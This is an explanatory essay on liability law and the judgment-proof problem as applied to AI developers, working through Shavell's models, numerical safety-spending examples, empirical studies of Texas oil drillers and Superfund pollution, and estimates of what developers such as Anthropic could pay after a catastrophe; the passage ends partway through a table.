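# Judgment-proof developers and the limits of liability for harm from released AI models

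## How is liability meant to restrain the release of a dangerous model?

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Lawyers and economists have proposed it as a way to make AI companies careful about what they release. A developer, the party that trains and releases a model, gains money or standing from the release. But if somebody uses the model to break into a hospital's computers, the people harmed are mostly strangers to the developer. A developer that expects to pay for such harm has a reason to consider it before release, as it already considers the cost of chips and salaries.

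Release takes two basic forms. With hosted access, the model stays on servers that the developer controls, and people use it through a website or through other software that sends it requests. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, and anyone can copy, run and alter the model. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a host can watch for suspicious requests, ask for proof of identity before unlocking some abilities, and cut a user off, while a publisher of weights can do none of these. Some arrangements fall in between. Anthropic, for example, gave one powerful model to certain parties, including those responsible for critical infrastructure, before releasing it more broadly.

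### The case for free access

Copying a model costs almost nothing, and one person's use doesn't leave less of it for others. Economists call such goods nonrival, and the textbook answer is that once somebody has paid to create one, everyone who wants it should have it free. If a developer charges $20 for a model that a student would value at $5, the student goes without and nobody is better off, because another copy would have cost almost nothing. Running the model does cost money for chips and electricity, but when the weights are public, the user pays that bill. A well-known gap in the argument is that a price of zero does not pay for training the next model, but the argument looks strong for a model that already exists.

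Openness also helps people who never use the model. Ramakrishnan notes that research into how models work inside often requires the weights, which outsiders cannot get from a hosted service, and that public weights might weaken the control a few large firms have over advanced AI. A model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities may be more useful to people who patch them than to people who exploit them, though he treats that as an open empirical question.

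The possibility of misuse gives each further copy of a model an expected cost. Suppose each copy carries a one-in-a-million chance of leading to $50 million of harm to strangers. The expected harm is then $50 per copy, and a developer that cannot tell a student from an attacker should hand out copies freely only if the average copy does more than $50 of good. The model is also nonrival for attackers, since one criminal's use of it leaves it just as useful to the next. Whether free access is efficient therefore depends on the size of the expected harm, and somebody needs a reason to estimate that harm before the developer releases the weights.

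### Externalities and the rules of liability

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an April 2024 interview on the podcast AXRP, Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives an example in which OpenAI sells a product to a customer whose use of it puts a third person at risk. The product's price does not reflect that person's risk. Internalizing the harm means making the party that causes it bear its expected cost, so that the party takes it into account.

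It matters a good deal that the victims are not the developer's customers. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) explains that customers who know a product is risky will pay less for it, so the market partly disciplines sellers when the customers themselves are at risk. A hospital that suffers a cyberattack cannot put this pressure on a developer it never bought anything from.

The hospital could seek compensation under tort law, which determines when the victim of a harm can recover the loss from whoever caused it, even if they had no contract. It could sue the attacker, and perhaps also the developer whose model wrote the malicious code. Whether it would win against the developer depends on the rule the court applies.

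Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to rob a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. A fully general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay, but he expects virtually all courts to reject that result. Shavell writes that in practice the law applies strict liability mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives.

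Under negligence, the more common rule, an injurer pays only if it took less than due care, the level of precaution the law requires. If due care for a new model includes testing whether it can help break into computer networks, a developer that skipped the test owes damages for a resulting break-in, while one that ran the test properly and acted on the results owes nothing, even though the hospital's loss is the same. Ramakrishnan regards negligence as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law.

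A party's care level is how much precaution it takes during an activity, and its activity level is how much of the activity it does, if any. A developer raises its care level by testing a model for six weeks instead of two, and lowers its activity level by releasing one model a year instead of five, or none. Shavell showed in 1980 that strict liability gives injurers the right incentives for both, while negligence, as courts usually apply it, governs only care.

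### The benchmark

The economic case for liability starts from a world in which it works perfectly. Let x be what the developer spends on care, p(x) the probability of a harmful misuse given that spending, and H the size of the harm. The cost to society as a whole is

x + p(x)H,

the cost of the precautions plus the expected harm that remains. More care makes harm less likely, but each further dollar helps less than the one before. The best level of care, written x*, is therefore the point at which the last dollar spent averts exactly one dollar of expected harm, or −p′(x*)H = 1.

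If the developer is strictly liable and has ample assets, and victims are certain to sue and collect damages for the full harm, then it spends x on precautions and expects to pay p(x)H in damages. This total is the same sum that society wants to minimize, so the developer chooses x* when it minimizes its own costs. The argument assumes that the developer is risk-neutral, meaning that it considers a 10 percent chance of losing $100,000 exactly as bad as a sure loss of $10,000.

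Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, works through a small numerical example that carries over easily to AI. Take a model whose misuse would do $100 million of harm, and let the developer choose between no safety work before release, a moderate amount and a lot. With Shavell's numbers read as millions of dollars, the choices look like this:

| Care before release | Cost of care | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's cost, no liability | Developer's cost, strict liability | Developer's cost, negligence |
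|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 3 | 13 | 3 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 6 | 14 | 6 |

Moderate care is best for society. With no liability, the developer takes no precautions, since they cost it money and the harm costs it nothing. Strict liability makes the developer's costs match society's, so it chooses moderate care. Negligence leads to the same choice if the court sets due care at the moderate level. The developer can then spend 3 and owe nothing, or spend nothing and expect to pay 15. It spends 3 and has no reason to spend 6.

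The best outcome here still leaves a 10 percent chance of harm. High care would cut that to 8 percent, but it would cost $3 million more to avert $2 million in expected harm. This result depends entirely on the size of the harm, H. If the harm were ten times as large, at $1 billion, and nothing else changed, the totals would be $150 million, $103 million and $86 million, and high care would be the best choice. A developer that has to pay for all the harm will make that choice without being told to.

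That last feature explains much of the appeal of liability for AI. To apply strict liability, a court has to measure only the harm. To apply negligence, it must also work out what each precaution would have cost and how much it would have reduced the risk, and it tends to leave out precautions it cannot see. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the mirror. For an AI developer, it might be how hard the testers tried to make the model misbehave. Weil makes a similar argument for liability over detailed safety rules. He told AXRP that nobody in government knows which steps would make an advanced model safe, and that the leading labs do not fully know either but have most of the expertise. He wants a developer to be as cautious as if it owned the world and stood to lose all of that value, even if that means waiting six months for better tools.

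The benchmark assumes that courts cost nothing to run, but Shavell's 2005 survey cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that reaches a victim. The benchmark also counts harm to strangers but not benefits to them, and Ramakrishnan objects strongly to this. A developer that captures only part of the good its model does, but pays for all of the harm, will hold back too much. Shavell and Weil have answered that the government should subsidize the benefits and leave strict liability in place. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy does not change what the developer wants its model to do with a particular request. If a user asks for code that is probably innocent but could be turned against someone, a developer that must pay for any resulting harm still wants the model to refuse, however generous the subsidy. Only a payment tied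 to answering such requests would help, and he doubts that any legislature will design one. The objection looks right about the direction of the error, but the size of the error depends on how much of a model's benefit the developer fails to capture, which the theory cannot determine.

### What the benchmark takes for granted

The developer's sum matches society's only if the developer can pay H. A party that cannot pay in full the damages for which it is liable is judgment-proof, a term that *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) made standard. In the billion-dollar version of the example, a developer worth $100 million would still stop at moderate care, because it cannot lose more than it has. Very large harms would make any company judgment-proof. Weil imagines a model that kills a million people, after which the developer goes bankrupt and most of the damage goes uncompensated.

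Victims must also be able to find the developer, sue it and win. If courts hold the developer liable in only a fraction q of the cases where harm occurs, its expected liability falls from p(x)H to q·p(x)H, and it takes less care. A hosted service can keep logs that tie an attack to a model, but Ramakrishnan points out that victims will often struggle to show which model was used when the attacker ran public weights on a private machine.

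The two problems are easy to confuse because both reduce the payment a developer expects to make. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan complain that writers had used the labels for them as synonyms, and propose separating them. The distinction matters when a court sets damages. If a solvent developer escapes liability half the time, the court can restore the incentive by doubling the damages when the developer is caught, but doubling them has no effect on a developer that could not pay the original sum.

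Finally, the developer must still be able to affect the risk. A developer that hosts its model can keep taking precautions for as long as the model runs, such as adding a filter or closing an account soon after it learns of a new kind of attack. A developer that publishes the weights has to take nearly all of its precautions before release, and a later lawsuit cannot recall the copies. The threat of liability can then restrain the developer only through what it expects when it releases the model.

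Any of these conditions can fail for an AI developer, and a single catastrophe could break all of them together.

### Where the ideas came from

The basic theory concerns injurers such as drivers, polluters and small manufacturers, not AI developers. Legal scholars began the economic analysis of accidents around 1970, and Brown proved in 1973 that strict liability and negligence can both induce the best level of care. Shavell distinguished care from activity in 1980. Summers's law review comment *Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983) analysed injurers who cannot pay or cannot be caught, and Shavell's paper on the judgment-proof problem followed in 1986.

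The argument over AI developers took shape in 2024, when Weil proposed strict liability for the most dangerous AI activities, along with punitive damages. These go beyond compensation for the harm that occurred, and would be charged in place of damages too large for anyone to pay after a catastrophe. The same year, Cristian Trout drew on nuclear power law, which combines strict liability with compulsory insurance. In a 2026 article, Ramakrishnan defended negligence against Weil's position, arguing in part that it gives better incentives to a developer facing bankruptcy, and concluded that no liability rule can replace regulation before release.

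## Why does a firm that cannot pay take too little care?

Shavell illustrates the judgment-proof problem with an injurer who has $30,000 and becomes liable for $100,000. The injurer loses $30,000, and the victims bear the other $70,000. The injurer therefore has no more financial reason to avoid a $100,000 accident than a $30,000 one. Strict liability and negligence lead to the same level of care only when injurers have ample assets.

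### Care under the two rules

In Shavell's 1986 model, an injurer chooses a level of care, x, and the chance of an accident, p(x), falls as care rises, as in the benchmark. An accident always does harm H, the injurer's assets, A, are worth less than H, and victims cannot protect themselves. Care takes effort but no money, an assumption that later writers have questioned. Shavell also considers risk-averse injurers, who would pay extra to avoid a gamble, but the argument is easiest to follow for a risk-neutral injurer.

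The best level of care for society, x*, still minimizes x + p(x)H. Under strict liability the injurer instead minimizes

x + p(x)A,

because A is the most it can lose. It stops adding care when −p′(x)A = 1, which is the point where the last dollar of care saves it one dollar of expected loss. That same dollar reduces the total expected harm by H/A dollars. So a firm with $5 billion that could do $200 billion of harm stops at a point where another dollar of care would have prevented about $40 of harm.

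In Proposition 1, Shavell proves that under strict liability care rises with the injurer's assets, and that an injurer with sufficiently few assets takes none. Suppose the first $1 million of testing would cut the chance of a $200 billion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point, reducing society's expected losses by $200 million. A firm with $500 million can lose only that much, so the testing would reduce its own expected losses by just $500,000. Since this is less than the testing costs, the firm skips it.

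Negligence works differently. Assume that the court sets due care at x*. The injurer can then take due care, which costs x* and removes all liability, or it can fall short, in which case it faces the same problem as under strict liability and chooses the same low level of care. It compares the two totals. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, write the asset level A′ at which the injurer switches as the solution to

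x* = x(A′) + p(x(A′))A′,

where x(A′) is the care it would take under strict liability. An injurer poorer than A′ ignores the standard, and a richer one meets it.

Under negligence, an injurer starts taking due care x* at an asset level below H. An injurer with assets of exactly H would take care x* under strict liability and still expect to pay p(x*)H in damages. Under negligence, it would take the same care and pay no damages, so complying is clearly better for it than taking less care, and would still be better if it were somewhat poorer. In that range of assets below H, negligence produces the right amount of care and strict liability produces too little. Below that range, both rules produce the same inadequate level of care.

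A firm with limited assets may find extra care worth the cost under negligence when it would not under strict liability. Under strict liability, a little more care makes a ruinous judgment slightly less likely, whereas under negligence, the step that brings the firm up to the standard reduces its chance of paying to zero. Shavell credits this point to Summers, who had shown it in a simpler model without insurance. The point applies only to care, and a firm with limited assets may also take up activities it should avoid, a problem that taking due care does not solve.

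### A $200 billion example

Ramakrishnan considers an AI developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. With no safety regime, the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent. A basic regime costs $10 million and cuts the chance to 1 percent, an advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5 percent, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1 percent. He uses these figures to argue for a negligence rule but does not show the arithmetic. The table shows it for strict liability, in millions of dollars. It does not yet subtract safety spending from the firm's assets.

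| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Firm's own expected cost, strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 4,000 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,000 | 2,010 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 200 | 400 | 205 |

The comprehensive regime is best for society, at a total cost of $400 million, but the firm does best with the basic one, at a total cost to itself of $60 million. Moving from basic to advanced would prevent a further $1 billion of expected harm for an extra $40 million, but it would reduce the firm's own expected loss by only $25 million, so the firm does not upgrade.

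Repeating the calculation for richer and poorer firms shows where each rule starts to work.

| Firm's assets | Strict liability | Negligence, if due care is comprehensive | Negligence, if due care is advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | None | None | None |
| $1–4 billion | Basic | Basic | Basic |
| $4–8 billion | Basic | Basic | Advanced |
| $8–30 billion | Advanced | Advanced | Advanced |
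| $30–37.5 billion | Advanced | Comprehensive | Advanced |
| Over $37.5 billion | Comprehensive | Comprehensive | Advanced |

Under strict liability, a firm chooses the best regime once it has $37.5 billion, less than a fifth of the possible harm. In Shavell's model, care varies smoothly, so any shortfall in assets reduces it. Here the firm has only four options, and the best is so much safer than the next that a firm with far less than $200 billion will still choose it. If due care is the comprehensive regime, a firm chooses that regime under negligence once it has $30 billion. This is a modest improvement, because only firms with between $30 billion and $37.5 billion behave differently under that standard. For them, the expected harm is $200 million under negligence and $1 billion under strict liability.

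Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence gives the $5 billion developer a "significant rational incentive" to adopt both the advanced and the comprehensive regimes. He says the strength of that incentive depends on how closely the developer expects the court's view of reasonable care to follow the reductions in risk. He is right about the advanced regime if the court treats it as due care, because the firm can then spend $50 million and owe nothing, while staying with the basic regime has an expected cost of $60 million.

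Under the comprehensive regime, by contrast, this firm will not spend $200 million on precautions. If it takes none, it expects to lose 2 percent of $5 billion, or $100 million, and the court cannot change that by setting the standard of due care more skillfully. Any rule that works only by taking a firm's assets after the harm has the same limit. It cannot get the firm to spend more on care than p(0)A, the loss the firm would expect if it took no care.

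Even the success with the advanced regime is fragile, because it depends on a difference of $10 million and juries are not perfectly predictable. If the developer puts the chance of a negligence finding at m under the basic regime and n under the advanced one, its expected costs, in millions of dollars, are 10 + 50m and 50 + 25n respectively. Even if the advanced regime ruled out a negligence finding (n = 0), the developer would still choose the basic one unless m were above 80 percent. And if a negligence finding were certain under the basic regime (m = 1), the developer would still choose that regime once n rose above 40 percent.

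On Ramakrishnan's own figures, a small chance of persuading a jury that it took reasonable care would not be enough to make the $5 billion firm careful. This is a problem for another of his suggestions. For models that misbehave egregiously, he would consider making the developer prove that it took reasonable care, and he argues that the developer would still have some incentive to be careful because it would have a small but meaningful chance of persuading the jury.

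The last two columns of the second table also show that a firm worth $5 billion takes *more* care when the court requires the advanced regime than when it requires the comprehensive one. Under the comprehensive standard, the firm decides that complying is not worth the money and returns to the basic regime, which doubles the expected harm compared with the advanced standard. Requiring only the advanced regime would therefore make this firm safer, but a firm worth $40 billion would then take less care, because it has no reason to do more than the court requires. To avoid this trade-off, courts would have to set the standard according to the defendant's wealth, which is not how negligence normally works.

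Ramakrishnan also argues, independently of this arithmetic, that under negligence a company's general counsel can tell its leadership that following or exceeding best practice gives some protection against insolvency. Under strict liability the lawyer cannot say this, so businesspeople and programmers, who may be less sensitive to the risk, make more of the decisions. This seems a plausible description of how companies work, and it might make negligence more effective than the calculation suggests.

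### Care that makes a disaster smaller

Care can affect the size of the harm as well as its probability. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer has the same 1 percent chance of losing everything either way, so it picks the more profitable release.

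Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, show that this is a general result. When care reduces the size of the harm but not its probability, an injurer under strict liability takes either the best level of care or none at all. It takes the best level only if its assets are at least

h(x*) + x*/p,

where h(x*) is the harm that remains after the best care. A firm that meets this condition takes the best care, stays solvent and bears the full harm. A firm that doesn't meet it finds it cheaper to take no care and lose everything if an accident happens, even if the best care would have kept it solvent. Once it has settled for that, spending a little on shrinking the harm would be wasted from its point of view, because it would still lose everything.

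Their example is a ship. Good navigation equipment makes a wreck less likely, while lifeboats greatly reduce the number of people who drown if the ship sinks. An owner with too few assets will leave the lifeboats off, but may then spend too much on navigation, because a wreck without lifeboats costs the owner more than one with them. For a developer, testing a model before release is like the navigation equipment, and being able to detect and stop an attack in progress is like the lifeboats. If the analogy holds, a developer that expects any serious attack to bankrupt it will underspend most on detecting and stopping attacks.

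Dari Mattiacci and de Geest favour a negligence rule here too, because a firm that can escape liability by having lifeboats has a reason to provide them. But the firm's assets again limit that incentive. A developer worth $500 billion that faces a 1 percent risk of liability can save at most $5 billion in expected losses by taking due care. If the riskier release earns more than that in extra profit, a negligence rule will not deter it.

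### Why the firm does not insure

Liability insurance could in principle lead the firm to take enough care. A firm insured for the full $200 billion would pay a premium that reflected the full expected harm, which would give it an adequate incentive to reduce that harm. But a firm that cannot pay for the harm usually won't buy this policy, for the reason given in Shavell's Proposition 2.

Take the $5 billion developer again, and suppose an insurer offers full cover at a fair price, meaning a premium equal to the expected payout. With the comprehensive regime in place, the premium is $200 million. The regime itself costs another $200 million, so the developer pays $400 million in total, against $60 million if it goes uninsured with basic precautions. The developer would spend 97.5 cents of every premium dollar covering losses that it would otherwise leave with the victims. A risk-neutral firm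 therefore buys no insurance as long as its assets are smaller than the harm.

Risk-averse injurers also buy no liability insurance if their assets are below a critical level. Above that level, if the insurer can observe their care and set the premium accordingly, they buy full cover and take the best level of care, x*, to keep the premium down. If the insurer cannot observe their care, the critical level is higher, injurers above it buy only partial cover, and their care generally differs from x* because insurance gives them less reason to avoid an accident.

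Shavell finds that nobody buys insurance under negligence. An injurer that takes less than due care and buys enough cover to benefit from it bears the full cost of its care plus the expected harm, x + p(x)H, and taking due care is cheaper. This assumes that everyone knows what the court will decide, and Shavell notes that uncertainty about the verdict might lead risk-averse injurers to insure. These results apply to voluntary insurance, and a legal requirement to buy it would change the calculation.

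### When care costs money

In Shavell's model, the injurer takes care by making an effort, like a driver who stays alert, but an AI developer takes care mostly by spending money on salaries and computing time and by delaying sales. This leaves less money for victims to claim, so the injurer's expected cost under strict liability becomes x + p(x)(A − x), where x is the amount spent on care, p(x) is the probability of harm and A is the injurer's initial assets.

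Care is cheaper for a firm that expects to go bankrupt. As Miceli and Segerson explain, building on a 1990 model by Beard, an extra dollar of care costs the firm only 1 − p(x) dollars, because victims would have taken that dollar anyway with probability p(x). Under strict liability, this discount can be large enough that a firm that cannot pay in full takes more care than is best.

MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, argues that Shavell's ranking of the rules reverses when care costs money rather than effort. Risk-averse injurers take more care under negligence when care costs effort, but MacMinn finds that both risk-averse individuals and corporations take more under strict liability when it costs money. The result depends on how likely the injurer is to pay under each rule. One explanation is that a firm is more likely to have to pay under strict liability, which makes the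 discount on care worth more to it.

Miceli and Segerson find a less clear-cut reversal. In their model, strict liability can also produce more care than negligence, but only when it raises care above the efficient level, x*, so the extra care costs more than the harm it prevents. Negligence still produces the efficient level over a wider range of assets. The choice of rule therefore depends partly on whether one wants the most care or the most efficient amount. Someone who thinks courts and companies underestimate the harm from AI might reasonably prefer the most care.

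But the disagreement hardly matters for rare catastrophes, because the discount equals the probability of the harm, which is at most 2% in Ramakrishnan's example. If safety spending comes out of the firm's assets, the asset level at which strict liability leads a firm to choose the comprehensive regime rises from $37.5 billion to $37.51 billion, and the level for negligence rises from $30 billion to $30.05 billion. The $5 billion firm still chooses the basic regime. MacMinn's objection has more force for likely harms, where the discount is large.

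### Texas oil wells

The theory assumes that firms notice how little they have to lose and act on it. The best evidence that they do comes from Texas, where a change in the law made it harder for oil and gas producers to use bankruptcy to avoid paying their environmental costs. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used the change to measure how bankruptcy protection had affected the industry.

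Oil and gas drilling in Texas suits the theory well. Thousands of firms drilled there, and four-fifths of them earned less than about $1 million a year. A well that a firm abandons without plugging, known as an orphan well, can contaminate groundwater, and a blowout, in which drillers lose control of the pressure in a well, can cost tens of millions of dollars. Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, an earlier version of the study, reports that the firms responsible for the smallest 20 percent of production accounted for nearly all the orphan wells and 95 percent of the rule violations. The state collected only about a third of the fines it imposed in 2001 and 2002, most often because the company had gone out of business with nothing left.

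In June 2001 the Texas legislature passed a law requiring every oil and gas producer to post a bond. Nearly all of the firms that posted one bought it from an insurer, which promised to pay the state up to a fixed amount if the firm disappeared without cleaning up. A blanket bond was $25,000 for up to ten wells and $250,000 for more than 100. A safe firm typically paid 1 to 2.5 percent of the bond's value each year, while a firm that insurers considered risky could pay more than 10 or 15 percent and might have to put up collateral. Before the law, a firm with a clean record could pay the state $100 a year instead of posting a bond, and most did.

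Each firm had to comply when it renewed its annual licence, and its renewal date depended on when it had first registered. Between March 2002 and February 2003, which firms already had bonds was therefore close to random. Boomhower could compare firms with and without bonds in the same month, at the same oil price.

Many small firms left the industry. Boomhower, in *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*, estimates that the requirement raised the share of firms leaving that year by about 5 to 7 percentage points. Among the smallest fifth of established firms, 28 percent left, compared with 16.5 percent the year before. Among the largest fifth, 7 percent left in both years. The smaller firms that stayed cut their output by about 5 percent.

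Safety also improved. The number of orphan wells left per lease by departing firms fell by 65 percent, and by 76 percent among the smaller firms. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 24 percent and blowouts by 69 percent. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on departures. Because accidents are rare, Boomhower had to compare several years before the law with several years after it, and other things could have changed in that time. He found no other new Texas rule that seemed likely to explain the improvement. Using neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison reduced the estimated fall in blowouts to 51 percent.

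Part of the improvement came from the departure of bad firms, which had 42 percent more violations per well than those that stayed. But most of it came from firms that changed their behaviour. In the 2015 version, firms that remained in business throughout cut their violations by about 16 percent and their blowouts by 62 percent, compared with 19 and 67 percent for the whole industry. *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the published study, shows violations falling noticeably among small drillers but not among large ones. This is what one would expect from Shavell's theory, since a firm that could already pay for its accidents had little reason to change.

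The bond requirement put extra money at risk, but it also gave insurers a reason to check on the drillers, so the results do not isolate the effect of assets.

### Parent companies and pollution

Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied a change in the opposite direction. American companies often run their factories through subsidiaries, separate companies whose debts the parent normally does not have to pay. But under the 1980 Superfund law, which makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, some federal appeals courts had held parents responsible when they controlled a subsidiary or merely had the power to. Other courts kept to the ordinary rule, under which the parent is liable only in cases such as fraud. In 1998, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests in *United States v. Bestfoods*. Parents then had less to lose from a subsidiary's pollution in regions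 where courts had used those tests, while little changed in regions where courts had followed the ordinary rule.

Akey and Appel followed factories belonging to 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. They compared factories that had the same parent, and factories that used the same chemicals, across the two groups of regions, which rules out many other explanations. In the five years after the decision, factories whose parents had gained protection released 5 to 9 percent more toxic waste into the ground than the others.

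They might have polluted more because they produced more, or because they took less care. Akey and Appel found no change in output or employment, but the factories became 15 to 17 percent less likely to improve their production processes to reduce pollution, for example by modifying equipment. Their use of cheaper measures, such as better record-keeping, did not change. The increase in pollution was concentrated among subsidiaries in weaker financial health. This is what we would expect if limited liability was the cause, because a parent's protection matters only when the subsidiary cannot pay.

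The effect is much smaller than the one in Texas. One likely reason is that a separate federal law still regulated how operating factories handled their waste, which gave them a reason to be careful besides the threat of a cleanup bill. The companies were also larger than the typical Texas driller, and many of their subsidiaries could have paid for a cleanup themselves.

Both studies support the first part of Proposition 1, that firms take less care when they have less to lose, but neither tests whether negligence would have done better than strict liability. The closest evidence on that question is a 2002 study by Alberini and Austin that Boomhower describes. It compared toxic releases in American states with strict liability and states with negligence, and found fewer accidents under strict liability except among the smallest firms. That fits the theory, but states differ in many ways besides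 their liability rules, and Boomhower is rightly cautious about such comparisons.

### From oil wells to AI developers

Even an AI company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can have a judgment-proof problem, because the problem depends, in theory, on the size of a firm's assets relative to the harm it could do. The large Texas drillers, which barely reacted to the new law, could presumably pay for most of the harm their wells might do. A developer worth $100 billion could likewise pay for a $1 billion cyberattack, but it could no more pay for a catastrophe that costs trillions than a small driller could pay for a serious accident.

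The harms also differ in kind. A driller that abandons a well is certain to save the cost of plugging it, and leaks and violations happen often enough for managers to learn from them and for insurers to set prices. A developer deciding whether to pay for another month of testing is weighing a small chance of an enormous loss, with no record of similar losses. Managers might pay less attention to such a risk than the theory assumes, in which case raising the amount at stake would do less than it did in Texas. Or they might be so afraid of destroying the company that they take more care than the expected loss justifies. The two studies can't show which is more likely, so the direction of the effect probably carries over to AI companies, but the percentages are a poor guide to how they would respond.

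Concern for its reputation should make a company more careful about harms it would survive. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that the damage a lawsuit does to a company's reputation deters it more than the money it has to pay. Reputation helps less with a harm that bankrupts the company, because the company loses the value of its good name in bankruptcy anyway. The people who run the company still have their own reputations to protect and may care about the victims, whatever the state of the company's finances. But their personal motives can also make the company less careful. Akey and Appel found that the increase in pollution came mainly from companies whose executives' pay rose with the riskiness of the business.

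The Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks to smaller, undercapitalized firms* (2026) describes a working paper, co-authored by the economist Catherine Hausman, that uses data on oil wells from California, Texas, Colorado and Pennsylvania. Large companies in these states tend to transfer their low-value wells to companies with smaller portfolios and lower profits, and the transfers are associated with greater environmental risk. Firms can therefore partly choose what assets stand behind a dangerous activity, whereas Shavell's model takes those assets as given.

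## How large a judgment could today's AI developers pay?

Ramakrishnan's hypothetical developer owns $5 billion, and by his figures a firm must own $37.5 billion before strict liability leads it to choose the safest regime. Several real developers now own much more than that. Others own almost nothing, and the victims of an attack cannot choose which kind of developer released the model used against them.

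### The $20 billion test

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, asked which developers could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion. That is roughly the most insurance any single company can buy, even in aviation or nuclear power, and Trout did not mean it as a forecast of the harm. A disaster could easily cost more. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 cost BP about $65 billion.

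Trout thought it extremely unlikely that another $20 billion of debt would leave Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft unable to pay. In mid-2025, each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

The startups were much less able to pay. Mistral had annualized revenue of about $30 million and a valuation of about $6 billion. Cohere's revenue was about $100 million, and Anthropic's was about $2 billion. Most of what these companies owned was software, brand names and the know-how of their staff, which tend to sell for little in a bankruptcy. Trout found it very plausible that a $20 billion liability would bankrupt them, with the possible exception of Anthropic, which might have persuaded investors to put in more money.

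OpenAI's ability to pay was less certain. Investors had valued it at $300 billion in March 2025, but by one estimate it had lost $5 billion the year before, and it probably did not have $20 billion in cash. Its survival would have depended on whether investors responded to the judgment by investing more or trying to pull out. Trout considered xAI better placed, partly because its backer, Elon Musk, was worth about $374 billion. This seems to overstate xAI's ability to pay, because shareholders normally do not have to pay a company's debts. Musk's fortune would help the victims only if he chose to spend it on them.

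### Anthropic's new money

Figures like these go out of date quickly. In October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus for selling shares to the public. The company held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, notes that at the end of June only two companies other than banks, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had larger cash reserves. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta therefore each had less cash than Anthropic, which Trout had grouped with the startups a year earlier.

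Anthropic then closed its share offering on November 20, 2026, at $83 a share. The company received about $91.6 billion, and a private sale of shares brought in another $26.0 billion, according to overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026). Added to the June figure, that makes roughly $240 billion, enough to pay Trout's $20 billion twelve times. This total doesn't account for fees or anything the company has earned or spent since.

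A $200 billion judgment would be harder for Anthropic to pay, because the company has already committed much of its money to contracts for computing power. Tully counts $630 billion in such contracts, of which 70 percent, or about $441 billion, cannot be cancelled. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the commitments in the same prospectus at $750 billion, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts them at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash in the first half of 2026.

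Anthropic could just about pay $200 billion out of its reserves, but it would then have $40 billion left to meet $441 billion of firm commitments. According to Mills, the company has warned that missing some payments could put it in default on other contracts, make debts due early and threaten its access to computing power, without which it would have nothing to sell.

If the developer went bankrupt before paying, the victims would have to share what was left with other creditors. If its suppliers claimed the full $441 billion, the victims claimed $200 billion, and both groups ranked equally, the $240 billion would cover about 37 cents of each dollar claimed, and the victims would receive about $75 billion. The suppliers would probably lose less than the full amount, since they could sell the computing power to someone else. If they recovered half of the $441 billion that way, the victims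 would receive about $114 billion.

Anthropic acknowledges that it could face a loss it could not cover. It told investors that people could misuse its models for malware and attacks on infrastructure, and that misuse in biology could do even greater harm. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning that after a catastrophe "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," might have the capacity to pay. The company also listed liability, new regulatory expenses and a loss of customers' trust as possible consequences of a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

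### Universities and individuals

Universities and private individuals also publish models, often by altering one that a larger developer has released. Harvard has an endowment of more than $50 billion, but donors have restricted most of it to particular purposes, so creditors may be unable to reach it. Most universities have far smaller endowments. An American state university may share its state's protection from lawsuits. Texas, for example, caps what the state can owe for injuries and deaths at $500,000 per incident.

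An individual who modifies a released model is judgment-proof for almost any serious harm. The median American household had a net worth of about $193,000 in 2022, and bankruptcy law would let it keep some of that. If a person removed a model's safeguards, posted the result online, and thereby contributed to a $1 billion attack, $193,000 would cover about 0.02% of the loss.

 

The table gives rough estimates of what each kind of developer could pay.

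| Developer | $1 billion | $20 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, over several years | In part |
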